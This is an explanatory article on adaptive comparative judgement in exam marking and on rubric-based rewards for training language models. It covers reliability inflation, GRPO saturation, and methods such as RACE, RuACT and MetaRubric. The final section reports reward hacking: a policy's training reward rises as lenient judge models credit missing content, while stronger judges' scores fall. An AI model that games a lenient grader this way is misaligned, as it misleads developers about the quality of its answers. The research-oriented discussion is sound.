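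Questions about treatment are harder and usually need a randomised trial, because a patient's record shows what happened under the treatment she received, not what would have happened under another. McCoy told The Gateway that he plans clinical trials of whether AI improves patients' outcomes. Such a trial would measure the model together with the doctors who use it, so a good result might partly reflect doctors ignoring its worst advice. Researchers could check the model's reasoning separately by also recording its probabilities before each test result came back.

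## Adaptive comparative judgement: ranking work without a rubric

A script concordance panel fixes the best answers before any candidate takes the test, so candidates can match those answers but not beat them. In comparative judgement, experts look at two finished pieces of work side by side and decide which is better. A statistical model turns many such decisions, usually by many judges, into a score for each piece. In adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ), earlier results determine which pieces the judges compare next.

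Adaptive comparative judgement appears to have no ceiling, because there is no maximum mark and nobody has to describe a brilliant essay in advance. If two history essays both get 85 marks under a rubric but one is clearly better, a judge can pick the better one.

### From Thurstone to Pollitt

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that people's impressions of an object vary from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. On that assumption, the more people agree that one drawing is better than another, the further apart the two must be in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, report that Thurstone suggested using the method for handwriting and children's drawings. In 1978 Andrich replaced the bell curve with the formula that Rasch had used for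 test questions. Statisticians call the result the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

British examination boards have used comparisons since 1996 to check whether their standards match. In 2004 Alastair Pollitt, then at Cambridge Assessment, proposed that boards should stop marking examinations and compare candidates' work instead. His main statistical argument was that a judge's personal standard cancels out. If every essay seems s points worse to a severe judge than it is, she sees essays of quality vA and vB as vA − s and vB − s, but the difference between them is still vA − vB. She and a lenient judge would therefore choose the same essay, even if he thought both were good and she thought both were poor.

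Richard Kimbell worked on e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that developed digital portfolios for design and technology. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) describes an early attempt in which six researchers shared 20 paper portfolios around a table and had to wait for each other to finish with the ones they needed. Their ranking correlated at 0.89 with an earlier one. Putting the portfolios online removed the waiting, and in 2009 the project reported a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios. Pollitt published a full account of the adaptive method in 2012.

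### Turning choices into a scale

The model gives each piece of work a value, v, and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two values:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB)))

As in the Rasch model for tests, an advantage of one logit gives a 73% chance of success. Only the differences between values matter, so analysts usually set the average at 0.

Suppose judges compare four essays, A to D, and see each of the six pairs twice. A and B win one comparison each, as do B and C, and C and D. A beats C twice and D twice, and B beats D twice.

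| Essay | Wins out of 6 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.4 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | −0.7 |
| D | 1 | −1.4 |

To find these values, a computer can start with all four essays at 0, where the model predicts three wins for each. A has five wins, so the computer raises A's value, and it lowers D's because D has fewer than three. It then recalculates the predicted wins and adjusts the values again until the predictions match the results. At the final values, A has a 67% chance of beating B, 89% against C and 94% against D. Those chances add up to 2.5 expected wins from one comparison with each of the other essays, or 5 from two.

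Here the order of the essays follows directly from their wins, because all four were compared with the same essays. When essays are compared with different ones, the model also takes the values of those other essays into account. An essay that wins half its comparisons with excellent essays gets a higher value than one that wins half its comparisons with poor ones.

### Choosing the pairs

Comparing every essay with every other quickly becomes impractical. With n essays there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four essays but 158,766 for 564. If A beats B and B beats C, however, those results are also evidence of how A compares with C. Judges therefore need to compare only a sample of the pairs, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of essays.

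Adaptive pairing is designed to get more information from each comparison. As with test questions, a comparison provides the most information when both essays are equally likely to win. A comparison between essays four logits apart provides only 7% of the maximum, because the result is nearly certain.

In the e-scape trial, the software chose the first pairs at random. It then used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, pairing portfolios that had won the same number of comparisons. After four rounds, the portfolios were in five groups, from no wins to four. From then on, the software estimated the portfolios' values and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. At that distance, the stronger portfolio should win about two times in three. Such a comparison provides 90% of the maximum information, and judges can usually still see the difference.

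Pollitt expected savings like those of adaptive tests such as the NCLEX, some of which need half as many questions as a conventional test. The e-scape judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of those possible, but much of that saving did not come from adaptive pairing, because random pairing also needs only a small sample of the possible pairs. Simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, reported by Kimbell, give a fairer estimate. When judges could distinguish the pieces well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing, with each piece compared at least once per round.

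### Very high reliability

Researchers usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

The observed variance measures how widely the estimated values are spread. The mean squared error is the average of the squared standard errors, so it estimates how much of that variance is due to chance. SSR is the share of the observed variance that remains after subtracting the mean squared error, and a value of 1 would mean the estimates contained no error.

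Whitehouse and Pollitt tested the method for AQA, one of England's examination boards, using 564 answers to an AS-level geography question. Students usually sit AS-levels a year after their GCSEs. The question asked whether soft engineering is a better way to manage river floods than hard engineering. The answers' values had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Squaring these gives 24.6 and 0.66, so SSR was (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6, or 0.97. Other large trials had similar results.

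| Work compared | Pieces | Judges | Comparisons | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design portfolios (e-scape) | 357 | 28 | 3,416 | 0.95 |
| Writing by children aged 9 to 11 | 1,000 | 54 | 8,161 | 0.96 |
| AS-level geography essays | 564 | 23 | 3,519 | 0.97 |

Whitehouse and Pollitt contrast their 0.97 with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar geography question. But each mark came from one person reading an essay once, while judges in the trial compared each essay about 12.5 times. By the formula for averaging clinical examiners' ratings, if a single mark has a reliability of 0.59, the average of 12 or 13 marks would have a reliability of about 0.95. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from repeated judging.

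The geography values also look too widely spread to be true. The best essay had a value of 10.5, so according to the model an average essay would beat it about once in 36,000 comparisons. Tired judges must choose the wrong essay by accident more often than that.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates the figure

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reported simulations in which adaptive pairing substantially inflated SSR. SSR could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random, so that no essay was really better than any other.

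The Swiss rounds help explain how this can happen. Suppose all the essays are equally good and each judge decides by tossing a coin. After three rounds, an eighth of the essays have won three times by luck. The software pairs these with one another, and half of them win again. The model then places the winners higher because their rivals appear very strong, although those rivals were only lucky too. At the bottom of the scale, unlucky essays lose to one another and appear worse than they are. Under random pairing, an essay with four lucky wins would mostly have beaten rivals with ordinary records, and the model would place it lower.

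The problem remains even when essays really differ in quality. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) point out in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that when judges compare two strong essays of similar quality, they have to choose one, and its estimated quality rises sharply because it was preferred to another strong essay. Enough further comparisons would correct the estimate, but most studies stop after ten or twenty per essay.

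SSR then rises because its formula includes the observed variance. If the values have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a typical error of 0.75, SSR is 0.75. If adaptive pairing raises the standard deviation to 4.5 and the reported error rises only to 0.9, SSR becomes 0.96, although the judges are no more consistent.

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulated data did not resemble real assessments, so Bramley and Sylvia Vitello tested the method on 150 essays from a GCSE English paper, with experienced examiners as judges. Eighteen judges compared the essays under adaptive pairing and another 16 compared them under random pairing, with 13 or 14 comparisons per essay in each case. Judges from the adaptive study also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, which was meant to pair each one with every other. This design had no adaptive pairing to stretch the scale, so the researchers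 could use it to measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched.

In an early account, Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, gave these figures.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, as first calculated | 0.97 |
| Adaptive, judged by the all-play-all comparisons | 0.82 |
| Random pairing | 0.70 |

The adaptive values had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.77 for random pairing and 1.52 for all the comparisons combined. Hamilton and Tawn also note that the adaptive data alone had a higher SSR than the combined data. Adding comparisons should make a ranking more reliable, so this strongly suggests that the statistic was wrong.

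The corrected figure of 0.82 is still higher than 0.70, so adaptive pairing may have made the ranking somewhat more precise. But the two studies used different judges, and the adaptive scores agreed no better with outside evidence. Vitello and Bramley found that the random-pairing scores correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found that the random-pairing scores also agreed better with the students' other results in English language and literature.

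A simpler check is to have two separate teams rank the same work. If both rankings had a reliability of 0.95, their correlation should be about 0.95. Kimbell reports a trial for the International Baccalaureate, using theory of knowledge essays, in which SSR was 0.95 but the correlation between the two teams' rankings was only 0.64. In two mathematics studies, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, closer to the SSR of around 0.9. Part of the gap in the essay trial may come from the teams disagreeing about what makes a good essay, which SSR from a single team would not measure either.

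### Repairs

The simplest fix is to make the pairing less adaptive. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, investigating for the company that ran the e-scape software, recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired essays, instead of 0.67. They advised completing at least 15 rounds before trusting SSR if the gap was 1.5, or at least 12 if it was 2.5. The AQA trial stopped after 12½ rounds.

A wider gap loses much of the efficiency that adaptive pairing was meant to provide. Comparing essays 1.5 logits apart provides about 60% of the maximum information, and comparing essays 2.5 logits apart provides about 28%. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation and 20 would bring SSR above 0.9. But he also asked whether adaptive pairing was worth having, since random pairing gives a secure result with a few more rounds. Kimbell prefers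 to reduce the adaptivity rather than remove it, and the company that now owns the software has adopted the wider gap. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

Hamilton and Tawn tried to improve the estimates while keeping adaptive pairing. Many studies adjust each essay's total number of wins by up to 0.3, moving it slightly away from all wins or all losses. The size of the adjustment depends on the share of comparisons the essay has won. Under adaptive pairing, that share is close to half for many good and bad essays, so the adjustment is too small.

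Their preferred version, the α-adjustment, adds a small fraction of a win and a loss for each essay against every other, much as Wright added imaginary answers to a test. When α is 0.3, each essay gains a total of 0.3 imaginary wins and 0.3 imaginary losses. An essay far above the others would be expected to win nearly all of these comparisons, so the imaginary losses pull its value strongly towards theirs. Hamilton and Tawn applied several methods to the GCSE essays and compared the standard deviations of the essays' values.

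| Method | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All comparisons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.60 | No finite figure | 1.52 |
| Common adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The combined figures differ little between methods, so they are a reasonable guide to the true spread. Under adaptive pairing, only the α-adjustment comes close to them. But the setting that works best with adaptive pairing shrinks the scale too much under random pairing, and an analyst cannot be sure in advance which setting is right.

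Hamilton and Tawn also proposed measuring the bias and subtracting it. The analyst estimates the essays' values, treats them as true, and simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rules. If an essay's simulated estimates average 0.8 logits above its starting value, the analyst lowers the original estimate by 0.8. In tests with 100 simulated pieces and 20 Swiss rounds, this removed nearly all the bias. However, the method requires full details of the pairing software, which were unavailable for the GCSE essays, so Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to them.

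A board can also compare new work with a reference set of pieces whose values it already knows. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest something like this for essays that arrive late or that divide the judges. If the reference values are fixed, a lucky win can raise the new essay's estimate but cannot stretch the rest of the scale. A board could reuse the same set each year. Otherwise, a value of 2 only means that an essay is well above its own group's average, and nobody's value would rise if every student improved equally. However, the best piece in the set creates a new upper limit, because the board cannot tell how far above it to place an essay that beats it every time.

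Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They consider SSR a reliable substitute for measuring agreement between raters, but recommend a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. This is sensible for ordinary studies, but it does not protect against inflation, since the adaptive GCSE study would have passed the higher threshold easily. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) returns to the problem of choosing informative pairs, using a model that starts from a prior belief about the values, and repeats Bramley's warning about inflated reliability.

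### Better judgements or just more of them

Advocates of comparative judgement argue that people compare things more accurately than they rate them. Benton and Gallacher tested this on the same 150 GCSE essays, using marks that 17 examiners had each given to all of them in an earlier study. For each pair in the random study, they replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay an examiner had given the higher mark, and they decided ties at random.

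The resulting scores predicted students' other English results about as well as the real comparisons did. Placing two essays side by side therefore did not seem to improve the judgements. The benefit came from collecting many judgements and combining them with a statistical model, which examination boards could also do with marks. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's leniency removed nearly half of random comparison's advantage over ordinary marking.

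A comparison took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking an essay took about 7 minutes. But each essay was compared more than 13 times, which took over 20 minutes of examiners' time, as much as marking it three times. The comparison scores predicted other results about as well as the average of two marks. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, and faster judges or a harder subject might change how the two methods compare.

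These results provide little evidence about the very best work. The essays had a mark scheme that examiners could apply reasonably well, and Benton and Gallacher did not look separately at the top few. If an examiner gave two essays 40 out of 40, the researchers' method would have broken the tie at random, whereas a judge could still have chosen between them.

### The essay that wins every comparison

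That choice is the method's clearest advantage over a rubric. Judges can separate two undefeated essays by comparing them with each other, whereas two candidates with full marks stay tied however many examiners read their work. In a Swiss system, the number of undefeated essays roughly halves each round, so only one of 564 would remain after about ten rounds. Random pairing leaves more essays undefeated. In the random GCSE study, eight of the 150 essays had won or lost every comparison. The adaptive study evidently had none, because Hamilton and Tawn could estimate every value without an adjustment. Adaptive pairing therefore separates the top essays best, although it also stretches the scale.

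Judges can put the best essay first without establishing how far ahead it is. An essay that wins every comparison, like a candidate with a perfect score, has an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate, so analysts have to adjust the estimate to make it finite. Whitehouse and Pollitt's software added two imaginary essays, one that won all its comparisons and one that lost all of them, then left them out of the results.

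As with perfect test scores, the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Suppose an essay beats 15 rivals of equal value. If the analyst counts this as 14.7 wins and 0.3 of a loss, the essay's value is 3.9 logits above theirs. If she counts it as 14.9 wins and 0.1 of a loss, the essay's value is 5.0 logits above theirs. Under either adjustment, another essay that beat the same 15 rivals would get the same value.

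Even an essay that loses occasionally is hard to place if no other essay is close to it in quality. Fifteen comparisons with essays of equal quality give a standard error of about 0.5 logits. If the closest essays are 3 logits lower, fifteen comparisons give a standard error of about 1.2, and each further comparison with them reduces it only slightly. SSR does not show this because it uses an average error over all the essays, most of which have plenty of others of similar quality.

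A board that only needs to pick a prizewinner can have more judges compare the leading essays. If 15 of 20 judges prefer the first to the second, the first is about 1.1 logits ahead, with a standard error of about 0.5. If all 20 prefer it, the board can be confident about the winner but still has no finite estimate of the gap. It would need essays of quality between the two to estimate the gap, and there may not be any.

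### What the judges can recognise

Judges don't need a rubric, but they still need some idea of what to look for. *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023) describes the task as deciding which of two pieces has more of "a stated criterion". The AQA judges received two general statements about why geography matters and what a developing geographer can do, and had to choose the essay with more evidence of a higher level of development in these areas. Some judges found it hard to work without a mark scheme, and others ignored the statements and relied on professional instinct.

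This freedom can remove a limit set by the criteria. In their notes, several AQA judges explained their choices by the strength or complexity of an essay's argument, although the words "argue" and "argument" did not appear in the mark scheme. One teacher in the e-scape trial had been frustrated when excellent design work did not meet the examination board's criteria, and welcomed a method that could reward it. The comparison itself may also help. In an Australian study of children's stories, staff felt that comparing two pieces forced them to think about the qualities that set the pieces apart.

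How often this changed the AQA ranking is less clear. The essays' values correlated at only 0.63 with their marks in the real examination, which Whitehouse and Pollitt take as a sign that judges and markers may have used different criteria. But marking error could explain much of the difference. If one marker's reliability was 0.59 and the comparisons' reliability was 0.97, the correlation would be about 0.76 even if both measured the same thing. If the true reliability of the comparisons was 0.8, the expected correlation falls to 0.69. On the GCSE essays, Benton and Gallacher found a correlation of 0.80 between random comparison and the average of 17 marks, close to the 0.85 they would expect if the two methods rewarded the same skills.

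The AQA study also has some evidence on who should judge. For each judge, the researchers calculated a misfit statistic, which is about 1 when the judge's decisions agree with the overall ranking as often as the model predicts, and higher when they disagree more. Teachers who taught only at the level of the examination averaged 0.67, those who also taught GCSE averaged 0.82, and those who taught only GCSE averaged 1.19. Whitehouse and Pollitt conclude that judges should be teaching at the level they are judging.

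The recommendation is plausible, but only two of the 23 judges taught solely at GCSE level, so the difference could easily be due to those two individuals. Previous examining experience and the type of training made no significant difference, although with so few judges the study was unlikely to detect one. Slower judges also tended to disagree more with the ranking. But the slowest judge, an experienced examiner who was using the exercise to critique the assessment objectives, made decisions that fitted the ranking well.

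The misfit statistic measures whether a judge agrees with the others, not whether she is right. A GCSE teacher who disagrees with the others may be missing something in the essays, which is probably the usual explanation, but a judge who sees more than her colleagues would also have a high misfit. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest giving such judges feedback, removing them, or having others repeat their comparisons. That would improve SSR even if the judge was the only one who was right.

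Suppose 3 judges in 10 understand the history essay's discovery, that the clerks had switched from counting people to counting households, and prefer that essay. The other 7 prefer the competent essay on emigration because it is easier to follow. The model places the competent essay 0.85 logits ahead. Asking 100 judges instead of 10 would reduce the standard error from 0.7 to 0.2 and make the wrong ranking look more certain. The judges would agree even more if none of them understood the discovery.

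A second team can reveal disagreement between groups of judges, but two teams with the same training may miss the same things. Comparing the ranking with students' other results has a similar weakness if examiners with similar views marked those too. To test the judges directly, researchers could add a subtle error to copies of excellent essays, such as a conclusion that no longer follows from the evidence, and ask judges to compare each copy with its original. Judges who chose the original only about half the time would be unable to recognise that kind of improvement, however high their SSR.

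## AI training when every answer meets the rubric

Examiners can ask teachers to compare a few hundred essays, but an AI developer may need scores for hundreds of thousands of answers to train one language model. Many developers therefore have a second model mark the answers against a written rubric. A ceiling does more damage here than in an examination, where full marks don't change what a student has already learned. Once all of a model's answers get full marks, it stops learning from the rubric.

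### From rubric to reward

Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks such as medical advice, where a computer can't check an answer against a key. An expert or a language model first writes criteria for a prompt, usually with weights. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the prompt. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the answer's rubric reward, usually between 0 and 1. Some judges instead read the rubric and give a single overall score.

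A training algorithm then uses the rewards to change the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

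Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the policy writes four answers.

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | −1.4, −0.2, +0.2, +1.4 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 1.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. The best answer is only 0.075 above the mean, but dividing by such a small standard deviation gives it the largest advantage in the table. In the last row, the answers do not differ, so the rubric has no effect on the policy.

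If the rubric has ten equal criteria, the three weaker answers in the second row each miss one. Suppose they all miss the same one, a warning that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The developer would want a strong push towards the fourth answer. But if the missing item is a closing offer of further help, the policy gets an equally strong push towards a stock phrase. Giving that criterion a low weight does not help, because the division cancels the weight. In the third row, the criterion is worth one mark in a hundred, and the advantages are the same as in the second.

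Weights do matter when answers differ on several criteria, but experts do not always set them well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more of the score to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

The last remaining difference between answers may also be a marking error. Suppose eight answers all meet ten criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets. If the errors are independent, about 55% of such groups will contain at least one error, and the whole update will then come from the judge's mistakes. A 1% error rate is plausible. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three verdicts on each criterion and found that verdicts differed from the consensus 1.27% of the time on average. Judges probably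 make more mistakes on doubtful criteria than on clear-cut ones, though.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, to make the rubric's weaknesses harder for a policy to exploit. All the answers in a group lose the same criteria. If the developer drops three of the ten criteria in the ibuprofen example, the criterion about offering further help will be missing 30% of the time, and the group will then produce no update. The other 70% of the time, the advantages will still be −0.58 and +1.73.

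Another option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the second row would then be −0.025 and +0.075, so a small difference in reward would have a small effect on training.

### How often the rewards run out

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubric rewards are most informative about poor and middling answers, and become less informative as answers approach the limit of what the criteria can distinguish. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leaves every answer in a group with the same reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, on prompts covering mathematics, code, science and conversation. Qwen3-8B wrote both the rubrics and the answers, and a smaller model,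 Qwen3-1.7B, scored the answers.

The first attempt alternated between training the answers and training the rubrics on a fixed schedule. At each check up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of the groups had identical rewards, and at step 1,000, 44% did. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

Chen and colleagues then tested their own method, RACE, with eight answers per prompt. In 24.5% of the 32,653 groups, all eight answers received the same reward. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of them. High scores were common in general, but the published figures imply that they made a tie about seven times as likely.

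| Groups | Share of all groups | Share with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scored 0.8 or more | 75.4% | 31% |
| All other groups | 24.6% | 4.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rewards usually collapse because every answer meets all the criteria. This is plausible, but the judge gave each answer one overall score, so the data do not show which criteria each answer met. Eight answers that all scored 0.8 would also count as a collapse at the top. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites evidence that models asked for a score directly tend to bunch their ratings on a single value. Some of the identical rewards may therefore come from a small judge giving the same number to answers of different quality.

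When the rewards for a group of answers barely differ, RACE checks whether the answers themselves differ. If they are nearly the same in wording and meaning, it ignores the group. If they vary, it attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough groups have high and nearly equal rewards, training switches to the rubrics and rewards new rubrics for widening the score gap between the stored answers. Gymnastics officials similarly revise the value of skills as gymnasts improve, but they do not take the old scores as proof of which routine was better.

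RACE relies on the old scores and assumes that the higher-scoring answer is better, even though the old rubric barely separated the two. If the scores are equal, a fixed rule picks one. Near ties made up only about 5% of the stored pairs that Chen and colleagues examined, but a slightly larger gap could also come from a judging error.

The method still improved the policy, which averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, versus 71.3 for the best fixed schedule. When the policy also learned from the groups that RACE ignores, the average fell to 70.8. Groups with identical rewards have no effect, so the drop presumably came from groups with tiny differences in reward, which GRPO enlarges as in the ibuprofen example.

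The new rubrics were also more specific. One prompt asked for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The fixed-schedule rubric required "the correct maximum-area value", while RACE's required 144 square units and a reason why the best rectangle is a square. A small judge model can check RACE's version more easily, but a good school student would still meet every criterion. Late in training, 22–25% of groups of answers still had identical rewards.

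### Splitting the criteria that every answer meets

Even when total rewards differ, many individual criteria may contribute nothing. *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, on medical questions and recorded 122,768 cases of a criterion being applied to a group of answers. In 35.69% of cases every answer met the criterion, making it saturated. In another 25.19% no answer met it, and the paper calls such criteria unreachable. These two groups, about 61% of all cases, had no influence on which answers the training favoured.

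A developer cannot make a saturated criterion useful for training again by giving it more weight. If every answer earns two marks for naming the right drug, raising this to ten adds eight marks to every score. The advantages depend on differences between scores, so they do not change.

Answers can differ in quality even on a saturated criterion. A separate model judged how well each answer met the criterion and found differences in 71% of saturated cases. RuACT therefore splits saturated criteria into narrower ones. Suppose all eight answers earn the full four marks for explaining a drug's side effects. A model proposes narrower criteria, such as saying which side effect needs urgent care, and RuACT keeps up to three that some answers meet and others do not. The original criterion keeps two marks and the narrower ones share the other two, so side effects still count for four marks in total.

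The researchers tested this on 300 groups of new answers. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the rewards differed and whether the higher reward went to the answer that an independent judge model rated better. A tie in rewards counted as half right.

| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching narrower criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
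| With shuffled narrower criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Rewards unrelated to quality would agree with the judge about 50% of the time. The narrower criteria therefore separated many more answers but ranked them only slightly better. The shuffled criteria separated the most answers and ranked them worst, so a developer who checks only that rewards vary again could make training worse.

On four medical and scientific benchmarks, the policy averaged 56.5% after ordinary GRPO and 57.3% with the narrower criteria. A simpler method, which gave more weight to criteria that still separated the answers, also reached 57.3%, so splitting criteria had no clear advantage over reweighting them.

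The full RuACT method reached 59.1% by also using the unreachable criteria. It trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that can see these criteria, but only when the copy's answer earns a higher total reward. In a test of 100 cases with unreachable criteria, the untrained model met the criterion about 1% of the time without seeing it and 91% of the time when the prompt stated it.

Splitting criteria may also work less well as the policy improves. During training, the share of proposed narrower criteria that every answer met rose from 43% to 54%, so a model writing new criteria has to keep finding ones that some of the policy's answers still fail.

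### Choosing criteria near the model's level

Developers can also match the difficulty of criteria to the policy's ability, as the NCLEX matches questions to each candidate's ability. In GRPO, a criterion is useful only if some answers in the group meet it and others do not. In a group of eight, the chance of such a mix depends on how often the policy's answers meet the criterion.

| Chance that an answer meets the criterion | Chance that it separates a group of eight |
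|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

Yazdani and colleagues apply the statistics of examinations to this problem. They use item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, and give each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination. The discrimination is how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with the answer's quality:

P(answer meets criterion) = F(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

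F uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%. A neural network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and can update its predictions as the policy changes. The reward is the estimate of the answer's quality that best fits both the criteria it met and a prior assumption that it is about average. This assumption keeps the estimate finite for an answer with full marks, as Wright's imaginary answers did for a candidate with a perfect score.

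Suppose a rubric has three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior belief has a standard deviation of 1.

| Criteria met | Ordinary reward | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.07 |

An ordinary rubric reward would give the first two answers the same score. The model scores them differently because a fairly good answer is less likely to fail the easy criterion than the hard one, so failing the easy one is stronger evidence that an answer is poor.

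However, every answer that meets all three criteria gets 1.07, so a fully saturated group still produces no update. The method also does not help when only one trivial criterion separates the answers. Low discrimination would reduce the gap in estimated quality, but GRPO would rescale it, and four such answers would again have advantages of −0.58 and +1.73.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the new rewards on four sets of prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than it did when trained with ordinary GRPO. On the harder criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Two other models did about as well with either method, one scoring 0.2 points lower with the new rewards and the other 0.1 points higher. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

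The method's clearer benefit is that it requires less judging. The software estimates which criteria would reveal the most about the current answers and sends only those to the judge, much as an adaptive test selects questions. A policy trained with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them. This is possible because many verdicts are redundant. Depending on the dataset and model, 52–81% of the criteria had the same verdict for every answer in a group.

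Adaptive selection cannot raise a rubric's ceiling, because it chooses only from criteria that someone has already written. An examination board with a bank of easy questions would have the same problem. The information formula does not measure how important a criterion is. A criterion that half the answers meet may be trivial, and the method will avoid selecting it only if trivial criteria have low discrimination. The method also assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric rewards both thoroughness and brevity.

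Developers can change the prompts as well as the criteria. The RuACT researchers tested a method that discards any group of answers that all receive the same total reward. On two medical benchmarks, it averaged 47.8%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary GRPO and 48.2% for RuACT. Selecting prompts therefore achieved most of RuACT's improvement over GRPO without new criteria.

### Full marks that answers have not earned

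All these methods depend on the judge's verdicts, and a lenient judge can make a rubric appear saturated when the policy could still improve a lot. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

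To see how such errors affect training, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. Three stronger models scored Qwen3-8B's answers to separate test prompts, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. In both runs, the training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell.

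A further experiment helps to explain why. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. Judges that graded on the required content should have withdrawn nearly all the credit, but GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.5 may not have removed every relevant phrase. Still, incomplete deletions would have to be very common to explain retention rates of 70% or 80%. The stronger judges are also language models, and no physicians checked their scores.

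Suppose the judge gave the 1.0 answer in the ibuprofen example its last mark by mistake. All four answers deserve 0.9, so there should be no update, but GRPO pushes the policy towards the wrongly marked answer. If the policy learns to write every answer that way, they will all receive 1.0 and training will stop, even though they still don't meet the requirement. To a developer who looked only at the rewards, the policy would seem to have mastered the rubric. Harder criteria would not correct the mistake if the judge applied them just as inaccurately.

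To remedy this, Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, then use the lowest score. In the stent example, a content score of 0 would override a satisfaction score of 1. Their method also rewords vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

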